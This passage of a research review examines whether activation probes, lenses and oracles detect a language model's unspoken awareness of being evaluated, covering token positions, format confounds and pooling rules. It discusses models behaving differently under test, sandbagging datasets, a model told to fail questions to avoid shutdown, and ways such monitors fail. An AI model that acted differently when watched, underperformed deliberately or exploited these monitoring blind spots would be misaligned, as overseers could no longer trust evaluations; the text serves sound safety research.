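The marker responds strongly to what the system prompt says about evaluation:

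| Dataset | X100 prompt only | Told it is being evaluated | Told it is not being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that the marker has to do with evaluation. But without such a statement, the marker mostly tracks whether the model recognizes a prompt as a test question. If the original model had said that a prompt looked like a test question, the trained model added the marker 72% of the time, compared with 17% otherwise. If the original model had suspected that the user was testing it, the trained model added the marker less often than usual (11% versus 24%). The training data may have caused this. The second stage used benchmark prompts that had produced the marker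 and real conversations that hadn't, so the model could learn to associate the marker with the look of a benchmark question.

The label is also noisier on some datasets than on others. Donnelly and colleagues used one response per prompt because the overall share of responses with the marker hardly changed across eight samples, but that share can stay stable even if different prompts receive the marker each time. If 200 prompts each had a 12% chance of receiving the marker, the share would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.9 points on EvalAwareBench, a set of harmful requests with added cues that suggest a test. On BBH it was 1.1 points, far below the 3.4 expected if every prompt had the same chance.

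On BBH, the label seems consistent across samples of the same prompt, but on EvalAwareBench, much of it could depend on randomness in sampling, which no probe can predict in advance. This would help explain why probes did badly there, though eight samples give only a rough estimate of the spread.

### Eleven positions in one model

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the marker with three kinds of methods, all built on the original model, which has not learned what the section sign means.

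- **Linear probes.** Four of the ten come from contrasting prompts, including Hua and colleagues' pairs. The other six come from the original model's reasoning. The researchers compared vectors just before sentences that mention testing with vectors just before other sentences.
- **The Jacobian lens.** This method, developed by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates which words a vector disposes the model to produce later. It multiplies the vector $a_\ell$ by $J_\ell$, the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, and converts the result into word probabilities. The best score subtracts the log-probability of words such as "production" and "customer" from that of words such as "test" and "graded".
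- **Activation oracles.** An oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a vector inserted into its first layer. The question here was whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment.

They took vectors under the X100 system prompt and calculated AUROC on BBH, EvalAwareBench, WildChat and Triggers, which contains Abdelnabi and Salem's requests with invented websites. The table gives the median AUROC over the four datasets for the best probe at the assistant header and for the best lens and oracle scores. The last column is a comparison with 12 directions unrelated to evaluation.

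| Position | Probe | Lens | Oracle | Unrelated directions, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the user's message | 0.551 | 0.490 | 0.467 | 0.659 |
| Last ten tokens of the message, averaged | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.637 |
| Last token of the message | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.645 |
| Last token of the assistant header | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.692 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.609 | 0.686 | 0.568 | 0.662 |
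| 25% through the reasoning | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.503 | 0.551 |
| 50% through the reasoning | 0.519 | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| 75% through the reasoning | 0.491 | 0.531 | 0.512 | 0.549 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.474 | 0.561 |
| Four tokens into the response | 0.520 | 0.481 | 0.628 | 0.636 |

At the eleventh position, 16 tokens into the response, the probe scored 0.484.

All three methods do best at the assistant header. The improvement over the end of the message is large, considering that only template tokens lie in between. On WildChat, the probe's score rose from 0.499 at the last token of the message to 0.794 at the header. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately for each position, which could exaggerate the difference. But the lens averages over the same layers at every position, and its score still rose from 0.678 to 0.821.

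The model would produce this pattern if it gathered evidence of a test at the turn boundary. But, as with the probes for harm at an inserted header, that evidence might be equally present at the last word of the message and harder for a probe to read there because that word varies.

The results vary widely between datasets, which the medians don't show. At the header, the probe scored 0.850 on BBH and 0.794 on WildChat, but 0.527 on Triggers and 0.512 on EvalAwareBench, where the confidence intervals include chance. None of these four scores is close to their median of 0.661.

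The 0.661 result is also not clearly better than what an irrelevant direction can achieve, since the 95th percentile for the 12 unrelated directions was 0.692 at the same position. That threshold is somewhat too high because it combines the best unrelated directions from each dataset, and a single direction would rarely do that well on all of them. Still, only 8 of the 110 combinations of probe and position exceeded it, and none of those was at the header.

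One of the eight was at the first token of the user's message, where another probe had a median of 0.687. Causal attention gives that position access to only the system prompt and the first word of the request, so it can't encode a judgement about the rest. On BBH, that first word happens to predict the marker almost perfectly. Since a probe can reach 0.687 with access to one word of the request, a median of 0.661 elsewhere is weak evidence of recognition.

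The lens and oracle scores are also optimistic, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 22 lens scores and the best of the oracle scores using the same data on which they report them. Training the oracle may also have added little. With the same question and layer, the untrained model had a median score of 0.362. Reversing its answers would give about 0.638, slightly better than the oracle's 0.632, although one would need labelled examples to know to reverse them.

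### Why the signal fades during the reasoning

A quarter of the way through the reasoning, all three methods score close to chance. The model adds the marker after it finishes reasoning, so the information that determines the marker must still be available. The model could store this information at the header and retrieve it through attention, or work it out again from the request. In either case, a low score in the middle of the reasoning shows only that these methods can't read the information at that token.

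The kind of token may also matter. The six probes built from reasoning were trained on the token just before a sentence, which is usually a full stop or a line break, but a point 25% or 50% through the reasoning can fall on any word. The probe in the table did better at the three fixed boundaries (0.661 at the header, 0.609 at the start of the reasoning and 0.575 at its end) than at the three arbitrary points within the reasoning (0.491 to 0.519).

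This can't be the whole explanation, because the lens needs no labelled examples at particular positions and shows a similar fall. The 95th percentile for unrelated directions also drops, from 0.692 at the header to about 0.55 in the middle of the reasoning. Almost any direction picks up some difference between prompts at a template token, but in the middle of a sentence, differences between individual words seem to obscure it.

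The training is another possible cause. Donnelly and colleagues taught the model not to reason about evaluation, which may have weakened the signal in the reasoning as well as removing explicit mentions of evaluation. This would also explain the conflict with Abdelnabi and Salem, who got their best results from the reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem's label depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning, where the marker model had learned not to mention evaluation.

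When the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated, the header became less informative. The probe's score fell from 0.794 to 0.583 on WildChat and from 0.850 to 0.700 on BBH. The marker still varied between prompts, but perhaps for reasons other than whether a request looked like a test.

The probes ranked quite differently for reading and for steering. The direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs was the most effective for steering, but had a median of only 0.485 at the header, and 0.477 on WildChat. Adding it at six layers raised the share of WildChat answers with the marker from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%. A direction can therefore affect the model's behaviour even if its readings at the header don't show which prompts the model will treat as tests.

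Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken awareness, which is consistent with their figures, and they consider their model an easy case because it relies on conspicuous cues. The results don't show whether the header stores evaluation awareness. The researchers steered the model, but they report no patching or mean substitution at the header and no measurements of attention to it. Later tokens might read the information from the header, or the header might only be where it is easiest to decode. It is also unclear whether the header acts as an attention sink in this model.

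### Anthropic's contrasts in other models

Some of Anthropic's own white-box methods for Claude use different wording for the distinction between testing and real use. For Claude Opus 4.7, the company used a pair of sentences, one describing the assistant as talking with a user and the other as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". With its version of the Jacobian lens, Anthropic looks for the words "fictional" and "simulation" and compares them with a hundred neutral words such as "bicycle" and "kettle".

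Neither the direction from the sentence pair nor the lens score transferred well to the marker model. At the header, their median AUROCs were 0.555 and 0.531. The lens result depends heavily on position and dataset. On EvalAwareBench, Anthropic's lens score had an AUROC of 0.519 at the header, 0.658 at the last token of the user's message, 0.668 halfway through the reasoning and 0.667 shortly after the response began.

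On this benchmark, the header is one of the worst places to read Anthropic's score, although it is the best on WildChat and BBH (0.676 and 0.542). The model may represent words about fiction when it processes an implausible scenario, and words about tests and grades when it is about to answer. If so, "this is fictional" and "this is a test question" are separate facts that a model can represent at different positions, and results from probing for one would be of little use in finding the best position to probe for the other.

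*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar problem with transfer after testing nine contrasts for steering Kimi-K2.5, a model with public weights. Four of the contrasts came from Anthropic's reports on Claude. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its evaluation awareness. In a separate model trained to behave differently in tests, the study distinguishes directions for recognizing the situation from directions for choosing an action. Steering along a recognition direction made the model behave more as it does in tests, but did not proportionally increase how often it mentioned tests.

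The choice of tokens also affects Anthropic's published rates. For Opus 4.6, a completion counts as aware if any of 50 random output tokens shows a sign of awareness. This rule can catch a brief signal anywhere in the output, but it also increases false positives. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of completions without any awareness would still count as aware. Because the method samples only the model's output, it doesn't examine the template tokens before the reply, where the marker model's awareness was easiest to decode.

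## Whether the probe reads "test" or reads the format

Most of the evaluation-awareness probes described so far had to separate benchmark prompts from real requests, which look different. A benchmark prompt often poses one self-contained question in neutral language, lists lettered options on separate lines and asks for an answer in a fixed form. Real users type a sentence or two and perhaps paste something underneath. A model has to track these differences to answer properly, so a probe that detects four lettered options could score well even on a model that doesn't represent being tested.

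Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how well surface features distinguish tests from real requests in the 400 prompts about situational awareness that Nguyen and colleagues used. A simple classifier based only on which words occurred in a prompt, with no language model, reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" were associated with tests, and "write" and "me" with real requests.

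### Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tried to separate a prompt's layout from its origin by collecting prompts with all four combinations. Test questions with a benchmark layout came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Real requests without that layout were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For tests without a benchmark layout, Devbunova used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. For real requests with a benchmark layout, the language model DeepSeek-V3 selected suitable ShareGPT messages and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems. Devbunova instructed it to preserve the content and not to mention testing.

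Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova therefore sampled the messages to match the benchmark questions in length, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups.

The probe was a logistic regression on the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained one version in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real requests, and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each version classified as tests at layer 24.

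| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual first lines | Real requests | Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified 94–95% of the rewritten requests as tests at layers 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when DeepSeek-V3 made them formal and academic without adding a benchmark layout. An early batch of rewrites accidentally included some answers, and the probe classified only 55–70% of that batch as tests, so it may partly be detecting that a question is unanswered.

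The 0% for MuTual is much weaker evidence against the probe, because the first line of a dialogue, without the rest of the conversation or the candidate replies, contains nothing to show that it comes from a test. Even a model with perfect evaluation awareness should treat it as ordinary conversation.

For the same reason, the second row is weaker evidence than it looks for Devbunova's conclusion that a probe can learn the real distinction once layout no longer predicts the label. A probe can classify every MuTual line as a test only by recognizing MuTual, perhaps by its style or its length, which Devbunova did not match. It could similarly recognize the rewritten requests by DeepSeek-V3's style. The prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so recognizing the collections would be enough to classify them. Neither version classified any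 of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although all of them are.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares 37 open models and finds that the test detection seen in their behaviour is mostly sensitivity to benchmark format, but that models with at least 8 billion parameters also have an internal representation that doesn't depend on format. Devbunova's model is about that size. The two findings are compatible, because a probe trained on benchmark questions and real requests can pick up format even if the model also represents something more abstract.

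### Tokens that are themselves the format

The problem is worse at non-content positions because line breaks, option letters and separators make up much of a benchmark's layout. A probe applied to them can detect the format from the tokens alone.

They can also distort an average over the whole prompt. Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens are such formatting tokens, with an average projection of $s_f$ onto the probe direction, and the rest average $s_c$. The prompt's score is then

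$$s = p\,s_f + (1-p)\,s_c .$$

With $s_f = 5$ and $s_c = 0$, a 60-token multiple-choice question with 12 formatting tokens scores 1, and a 60-token request with none scores 0. Because the prompts have the same length, comparing scores with prompt length would not reveal the cause. Counting special characters would identify only some of the formatting tokens, because option letters are ordinary letters.

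Noël shows how sensitive published scores are to such details. Descriptions of these probes often don't specify whether the average includes the BOS token and whitespace-only tokens, how the prompt file encodes line breaks, whether long prompts are truncated, or which layers count. Across 12 versions that all fit one published description, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, about ten times as much as the choice of model. During the project, a file conversion that changed the encoding of line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

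Template tokens after the message avoid the first problem because they are the same for every prompt. But they can attend to the whole message, so their vectors can still encode its length, the number of line breaks or the presence of lettered options. The model also predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token. That word is often a letter or number for a benchmark question and the start of a sentence for an ordinary request, so a probe there could separate the two groups by the kind of answer to come. Patching this vector from a benchmark question into an ordinary request wouldn't rule out these explanations, because it would transfer information about the layout and the planned answer along with any recognition of a test.

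### An opening word that predicts the marker

The first token of the user's message is a particularly clear example of a misleading position to probe in the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark suspected tests with a section sign. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and they found that this word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Their main probe scored 0.979 at that token on BBH, but only 0.330 on WildChat, 0.497 on EvalAwareBench and 0.605 on Triggers.

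The system prompt and the template before the message are fixed, so on BBH the vector at the first word can take only two values. Any direction along which these values differ will separate the prompts about equally well, though the sign may be reversed. Anthropic's lens score had an AUROC of 0.022 at this position, which becomes 0.978 when the sign is flipped. Any of these methods could therefore get such a score without detecting evaluation awareness.

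The opening word probably predicts the marker because it reflects the type of puzzle or the required answer format, and the model treats some types as more test-like than others. Later positions can attend to that word, so they may look informative for the same reason. At the assistant header, the direction from Hua and colleagues' framing pairs scored 0.931 on BBH but between 0.443 and 0.494 on the other three datasets. At the start of the reasoning, it scored 0.427 on BBH. The scores at the two positions come from different layers, but a stable representation of being tested should transfer better than this.

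Without BBH, WildChat is the only one of the four datasets on which the main probe at the header clearly did better than guessing. Format could matter there too, since some WildChat users paste in questions that look like exam items.

### What simple baselines can rule out

Nguyen and colleagues argued against the format objection by showing that simple features of the text did worse than their probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, far above the scores for prompt length, special characters and random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

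The baselines rule out length and special characters as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out other surface features. The word classifier's score of 0.993 shows that such features separate these prompts almost perfectly, but it doesn't prove that the probe uses them. Noël points out that the word classifier learned from the correct labels, while the probe's direction came from separate questions, so the two scores can't be compared fairly.

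The random baseline can also give a false sense of security. A random direction is as likely to rank prompts backwards as forwards, so an average over many random directions stays near 0.5 even if each one separates the classes to some degree. Noël gives a rough estimate of how well a single random direction should do. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, and let $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ be the average squared distance of a prompt's vector from its class average. Both shrink by the same factor, on average, along a random direction, so the separation $d'$ in standard deviations satisfies

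$$\mathbb{E}[d'^2] \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the class averages are a quarter as far apart as a typical prompt is from its own class average, then $d'$ is about 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.57, counting either ranking as a success. Noël's formula predicts an average of 0.570 for the models in the study, and the measured average was 0.599. Choosing the best layer then raises the score further.

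For a stricter control, Noël took yes-or-no questions about being evaluated, similar to those of Nguyen and colleagues, randomly swapped which answer counted as "yes" in each pair, and then followed the same procedure as for the real probe. The resulting directions carry no information about evaluation. Their scores, measured as the distance from 0.5 at the best layer, were still 70% to 116% of those an earlier study had published for four Qwen2.5 models. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the published score was 0.190, while the directions from swapped labels averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format.

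The probe from Nguyen and colleagues scores 0.316 above chance, which would put it well above those control values. But Noël didn't run the control on Nguyen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, which also has many more layers to choose from.

### Pairs that differ only in framing

A better reply is to build the probe from prompts that differ only in what they say about the setting. Hua and colleagues did this with 16 pairs, using sentences such as "The following is a real scenario:" and "The following is a fake scenario:". Both sentences in a pair have the same layout and end in a colon, so the probe's direction can't reflect a difference in layout.

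Format can still affect the score. Heidari and colleagues built their direction from pairs of carefully matched sentences but tested it on real conversations and benchmark prompts, which differ in format as well as origin. A direction that overlaps even slightly with the difference in format will separate the two groups. Their random directions stayed near 0.5, which makes an accidental overlap less likely. But the direction could still overlap with format if words such as "benchmark" and "assessment" make the model predict exam questions.

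Noël kept the task text identical and paired each of six descriptions of an evaluation with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, which gave 36 directions per model. If each direction captured evaluation awareness, they should all be similar. Two directions built from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37.

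This isn't just because the average over the prompt included the descriptions' own words, since the similarity between pairs was 0.35 when Noël used only the last token. The last position holds much about how the prompt described the setting and comparatively little that all the evaluation descriptions share. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all 36, so a shared representation of being evaluated is still possible.

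The choice of description can reverse a study's conclusion. Noël kept the description of an evaluation fixed and varied the description of ordinary use. The correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another. These correlations come from only four models, but each description's trend was fairly stable when Noël split the test prompts in half.

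### Steering and direct statements

Steering experiments are a different kind of reply, because they show that a direction affects the model. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the evaluation side of their direction and had a judge rate from 0 to 3 how clearly the output expressed awareness of a test. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the rating, since it was already close to zero.

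Steering with this direction can make a model talk about being tested. But the marker model showed that a direction that works for steering can be a poor probe. On benchmark questions, this one could still respond mainly to layout.

Nguyen and colleagues had less success with steering. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and that it should get answers wrong, which lowered its accuracy on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a message saying that the model was deployed and need not worry about a shutdown recovered 83%. Of the other internal features they steered with, one for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. A change in behaviour after steering therefore doesn't show that the direction represents what its label suggests.

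In the marker model, steering towards deployment cut the marker's rate from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Where the format strongly suggested a test, it mostly outweighed the steering.

Telling the marker model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated was far more effective. This cut the marker rate to below 1% on every dataset, although the questions and their layout were unchanged, so the marker can't be an automatic response to format. But the model had learned to use the marker when it is being evaluated, and the prompt ruled that condition out. The model could follow that rule while still classifying the question as exam-like.

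Telling the model that it was deployed for an enterprise customer had much less effect. The marker still appeared on 98.3% of MMLU questions, and its rate on BBH puzzles fell from 63.2% to 61.0%. Donnelly and colleagues note that a deployed model can also be under evaluation, so the statement doesn't contradict the cues in the question.

Unfamiliar formats also suppressed the marker. Even when the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated, the marker appeared in only 6.3% of AgentHarm tasks and 0.4% of simulated workplace scenarios. Both involve agents and look very different from the training prompts.

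Layout largely determines when the marker appears, so a probe could still predict the marker from layout. Without any statement about evaluation, the marker appeared only 2.8% of the time on IFEval, a benchmark of free-form writing instructions.

### Whether recognizing the format counts

Some researchers would object that recognizing a test by its format counts as evaluation awareness. People recognize an exam by its numbered questions and tick boxes, and a model that receives only text has little else to go on. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) partly reflects this view. It asks models whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from deployment, and includes three indirect questions that rely on structural and pragmatic cues because direct questions may invite guessing from keywords.

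Results from the untrained version of the marker model provide some support. Remarks that a question looked like a test item appeared in 44.5% of its reasoning on BBH and 34.5% on MMLU, but suspicion that the user was testing it appeared in at most 1.5%. On Triggers, where the cues are invented websites and similar placeholders, the remarks appeared in 8% and the suspicion in 27%. For this model, recognizing a test format is a large part of evaluation awareness, although it doesn't always lead to suspicion about the user.

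Format can matter for safety too. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrites test prompts to resemble real use without changing the task or its risks. It reports that this raised a probe's deployment score by 30% and changed the models' behaviour. The higher score is unsurprising, since the method uses the probe to choose among rewrites. The change in behaviour is more important, because it would make results from the original prompts a poor guide to real use, whether or not the models had recognized them as tests. Still, rewording a request can change how a model responds for reasons unrelated to testing.

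The argument against counting format detection as evaluation awareness is that a model needs to represent lettered options to answer a multiple-choice question, even if it has never encountered the idea of an evaluation. To recognize a test, the model must also infer from the options that the question is part of one. A probe that detects only the options measures a representation that comes before evaluation awareness and may never lead to it.

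This distinction changes how to interpret Devbunova's 94.5%. Devbunova counts the rewritten requests as false positives because they came from real users. But the model receives only the prompt, not its source, and a multiple-choice question with no context is reasonable evidence of a test. The probe might have detected the model's sensible but mistaken inference that it was being tested, or it might have detected the layout, and the two-by-two design can't distinguish these possibilities.

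An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the evidence that the model is being tested while keeping the layout the same. If the system prompt says that a student is revising from old exam papers, the questions still have four options, but the model has much less reason to believe that someone is testing it. A representation of being tested should therefore weaken. It should also appear in a realistic agent task that has no benchmark layout, if another cue reveals the test. If the vector at a template token changes with the options but not with the information about the student, it stores the format.

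## How a probe study should choose, pool and test positions

Careless pooling across token positions can produce misleading scores even if the probe direction has nothing to do with format. For example, an average over all tokens can depend on prompt length because the BOS vector is the same in every prompt. If that vector projects to 400 on the probe direction and the other tokens average zero, a prompt of $T$ tokens scores $400/T$, which is 8 for 50 tokens, 2 for 200 and 0.4 for 1,000. If all the tests were shorter than all the ordinary requests, the probe would separate them perfectly without any information about testing.

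Tests might still score lower than ordinary requests even if the other tokens carried a real signal. If those tokens averaged 1 in tests instead of 0, a 200-token test would score about 3, still below the 8 of a 50-token ordinary request.

A projection of 400 is high but possible. In LLaMA2-7B, activation vectors have 4,096 entries, and the largest massive activation averages about 2,557. A typical direction of length 1 has a weight of about 1/64 on each entry, so the massive activation alone gives a projection of about 40. A direction with ten times that weight on the massive entry gives about 400.

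Leaving the BOS token out of the average solves this problem and also makes models easier to compare. Noël found that the largest OLMo-2 model doesn't add a BOS token but the smaller ones do, so averages over all tokens aren't comparable within that family.

### Which positions to mask, normalise or probe separately

A probe study should start with the first token that differs between the two versions of a prompt. Every earlier position has the same vector in both versions, so it adds only a constant to an average, and that constant shrinks with length. The study should mask these earlier positions when pooling but save their vectors as a control.

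The study should then look for sinks among the remaining positions, because they aren't always at the start. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, replaced one token of a text with the marker that normally separates documents. The strongest sink usually moved to that marker, even when the marker was three quarters of the way through the text. This happened in 88–95% of cases in a model without gates and 71–99% in one with gates. Dropping only the first position would therefore miss the main sink in such a text.

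Different ways of finding sinks can give different results. The simplest is to look for unusually long vectors. Another is to compare each vector's direction with that of the BOS token. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that later sinks in a Llama-based speech recognizer pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS token from layer 2 onwards. The most direct way is to measure the attention each position receives. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this for models that mix ordinary and linear attention, where the longest vector often changes position between neighbouring layers.

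Early tokens can receive attention from more positions than late tokens can, so a probe study should divide the total attention each token receives by the number of positions that could attend to it. Kim and colleagues also exclude positions near the end of the text, where this average is taken over only a few values.

A sink that comes after the cue may hold information about it, so a probe study should leave that sink out of the average and give it its own probe. The length of a sink's value vector helps decide which sinks to probe first. A late sink is a good candidate if, in several heads, its value vector is at least half the average length of the others. Fesser and colleagues used this one-half threshold for broadcast-like sinks, but in image models. A low ratio in one head also doesn't rule out a high one in another.

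Activations at sinks also need normalizing. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next word from each layer of a gated and an ungated model. In layers 8 to 28 of the ungated model, the probes did worse than giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability. Standardizing each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 closed most of the gap to the gated model. A smaller gap in layers 8 to 17 disappeared when they also excluded the first position.

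A linear probe can undo standardization by adjusting its weights, so the information behind the improvement was already there. Before standardization, the probe couldn't learn to use it within the training budget because a few dimensions were so much larger than the others.

A study of positions should calculate the means and standard deviations it uses for standardizing separately for each kind of position. If sinks and ordinary tokens share one calculation, a few huge sink entries can set the scale for both. This applies to difference-in-means probes too, but standardizing changes their direction, so the study should report whether it standardized.

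*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) excluded template tokens from a probe for high-stakes requests because they are identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the average. However, the vectors at template tokens after the message can differ between classes. It makes sense to exclude template tokens from an average over content, provided that the turn boundary gets its own probe.

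Because they excluded the chat template, their "last token" is the last token of the message, whereas Heidari and colleagues use the last token after applying the template. A study should therefore name the actual token.

### How pooling rules compare

Let $s_t$ be the probe's score at position $t$. The table shows the common pooling rules and how a BOS token that always scores 400 would affect each one if every other token scored far lower.

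| Rule | Score of the prompt | Effect of the constant 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | none |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | adds $400/T$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | every prompt scores 400 |
| Attention | $\sum_t w_t s_t$, with learned weights that sum to 1 | depends on the weight on BOS |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | every prompt scores about 40 |

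No rule for choosing or pooling positions is best for every property. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic requests and tested them on six other datasets. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a pooling method that gives high-scoring tokens more weight did best, with small differences between them. The last-token probe did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

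Bajwa and Poesio found the same for high-stakes requests in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. On real conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling, 0.755 with attention pooling and about 0.69 at the last token. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, a last-token probe was best, at 0.879, and mean pooling was worst. The replies in that dataset followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, such as the name of a country, so averaging diluted the difference. Attention pooling did well because it could learn to focus on that word.

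Long prompts make dilution much worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on harmful requests hidden in large amounts of code and on harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. They trained all but one of the probes in the table only on shorter prompts.

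| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Sum of several maxima | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% |

If a 100-token request scores 10 at every token and the 900,000 tokens of code around it average zero, the mean score is only about 0.001. Taking the maximum would find the request easily, but any one of the 900,000 code tokens could cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would trigger the probe 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A rolling mean is a compromise, because it requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly.

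An evaluation-awareness probe for agents would face the same problem if a single sentence in a long prompt revealed the test. Training on long prompts helped the attention probe, but Kramár and colleagues report that it was 22 times as expensive.

A study should also train and score a probe on the same positions, pooled the same way. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions learned at the last token and applied them to every token. Taking the maximum score across tokens gave a lower AUROC than reading the last token in every case. This doesn't show that maximum pooling is inferior, because the study never trained a direction for it. Nguyen and colleagues introduced a similar mismatch when they learned their evaluation-awareness probe's direction at an answer letter and then averaged its scores over whole prompts.

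Another weakness of pooling over content words is that the probe may detect only the words themselves. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) tested probes on a 35-million-parameter model trained on short stories. With attention disabled, so no position could receive information from another, the probes kept 50–80% of their accuracy. An evaluation-awareness study can run a similar check by applying the same pooling to the vectors before the first layer. If the score is nearly as high there, the probe is detecting test-related vocabulary.

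All of this concerns detection. To find out where a model stores a fact, it is better to report a separate score for each kind of position than to pool them. An average that includes the cue words can be high even if no other position holds the fact.

### A deception probe that depended on the averaged tokens

The choice of tokens can reverse the apparent effect of a change in the text, as one researcher showed in September 2026 with deception probes. In an earlier experiment, probes trained on role-playing dialogues had ranked answers backwards on a dataset about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They generally scored deceptive answers lower than honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 in five models.

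The researcher suspected the format, since the role-playing data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was structured multiple-choice answers. The follow-up replaced each sandbagging answer with a fixed sentence stating only the selected option. It used one probe trained and scored on the average over the whole answer, and another on the average over the last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answer | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
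|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence appeared to help when the whole answer was averaged, but to hurt when only the last four tokens were used. The changes measured by these two methods differ by 0.400, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.350 to 0.448.

This result is more credible than most comparisons of pooling rules because the researcher fixed the protocol in advance. The researcher chose the four-token window in exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B, then froze the main measure and tested it on 912 answers with Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used to design the follow-up. Later correcting a format error in some training dialogues changed the difference only slightly, to 0.395.

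The experiment doesn't show what caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence removed both the format and the reasoning that had justified the "deceptive" label. The confirmation covered only one model, from the same family as the exploratory one. In Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence had almost no effect when the researcher averaged the whole answer. Still, the size of the difference is a good reason for every study to state which tokens it averaged in both training and scoring.

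### Controls for position

The saved positions before the cue provide a placebo test. Every comparison there is a tie, so the AUROC must be 0.5, apart from rounding errors. Any other result means the earlier text differs, the token positions have shifted or there is a bug. In Donnelly and colleagues' marker model, the first word of the message would have failed this test because it differed between prompts and predicted the marker almost perfectly.

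The study should next vary the cue's position, placing the framing sentence before a given full stop in half of the prompts and after it in the other half. A probe at that full stop can succeed only when the cue comes first, and must score 0.5 otherwise. Repeating this for each delimiter shows whether a probe's success there depends on access to the cue or on something else about the prompts. It also helps distinguish local summaries from running ones.

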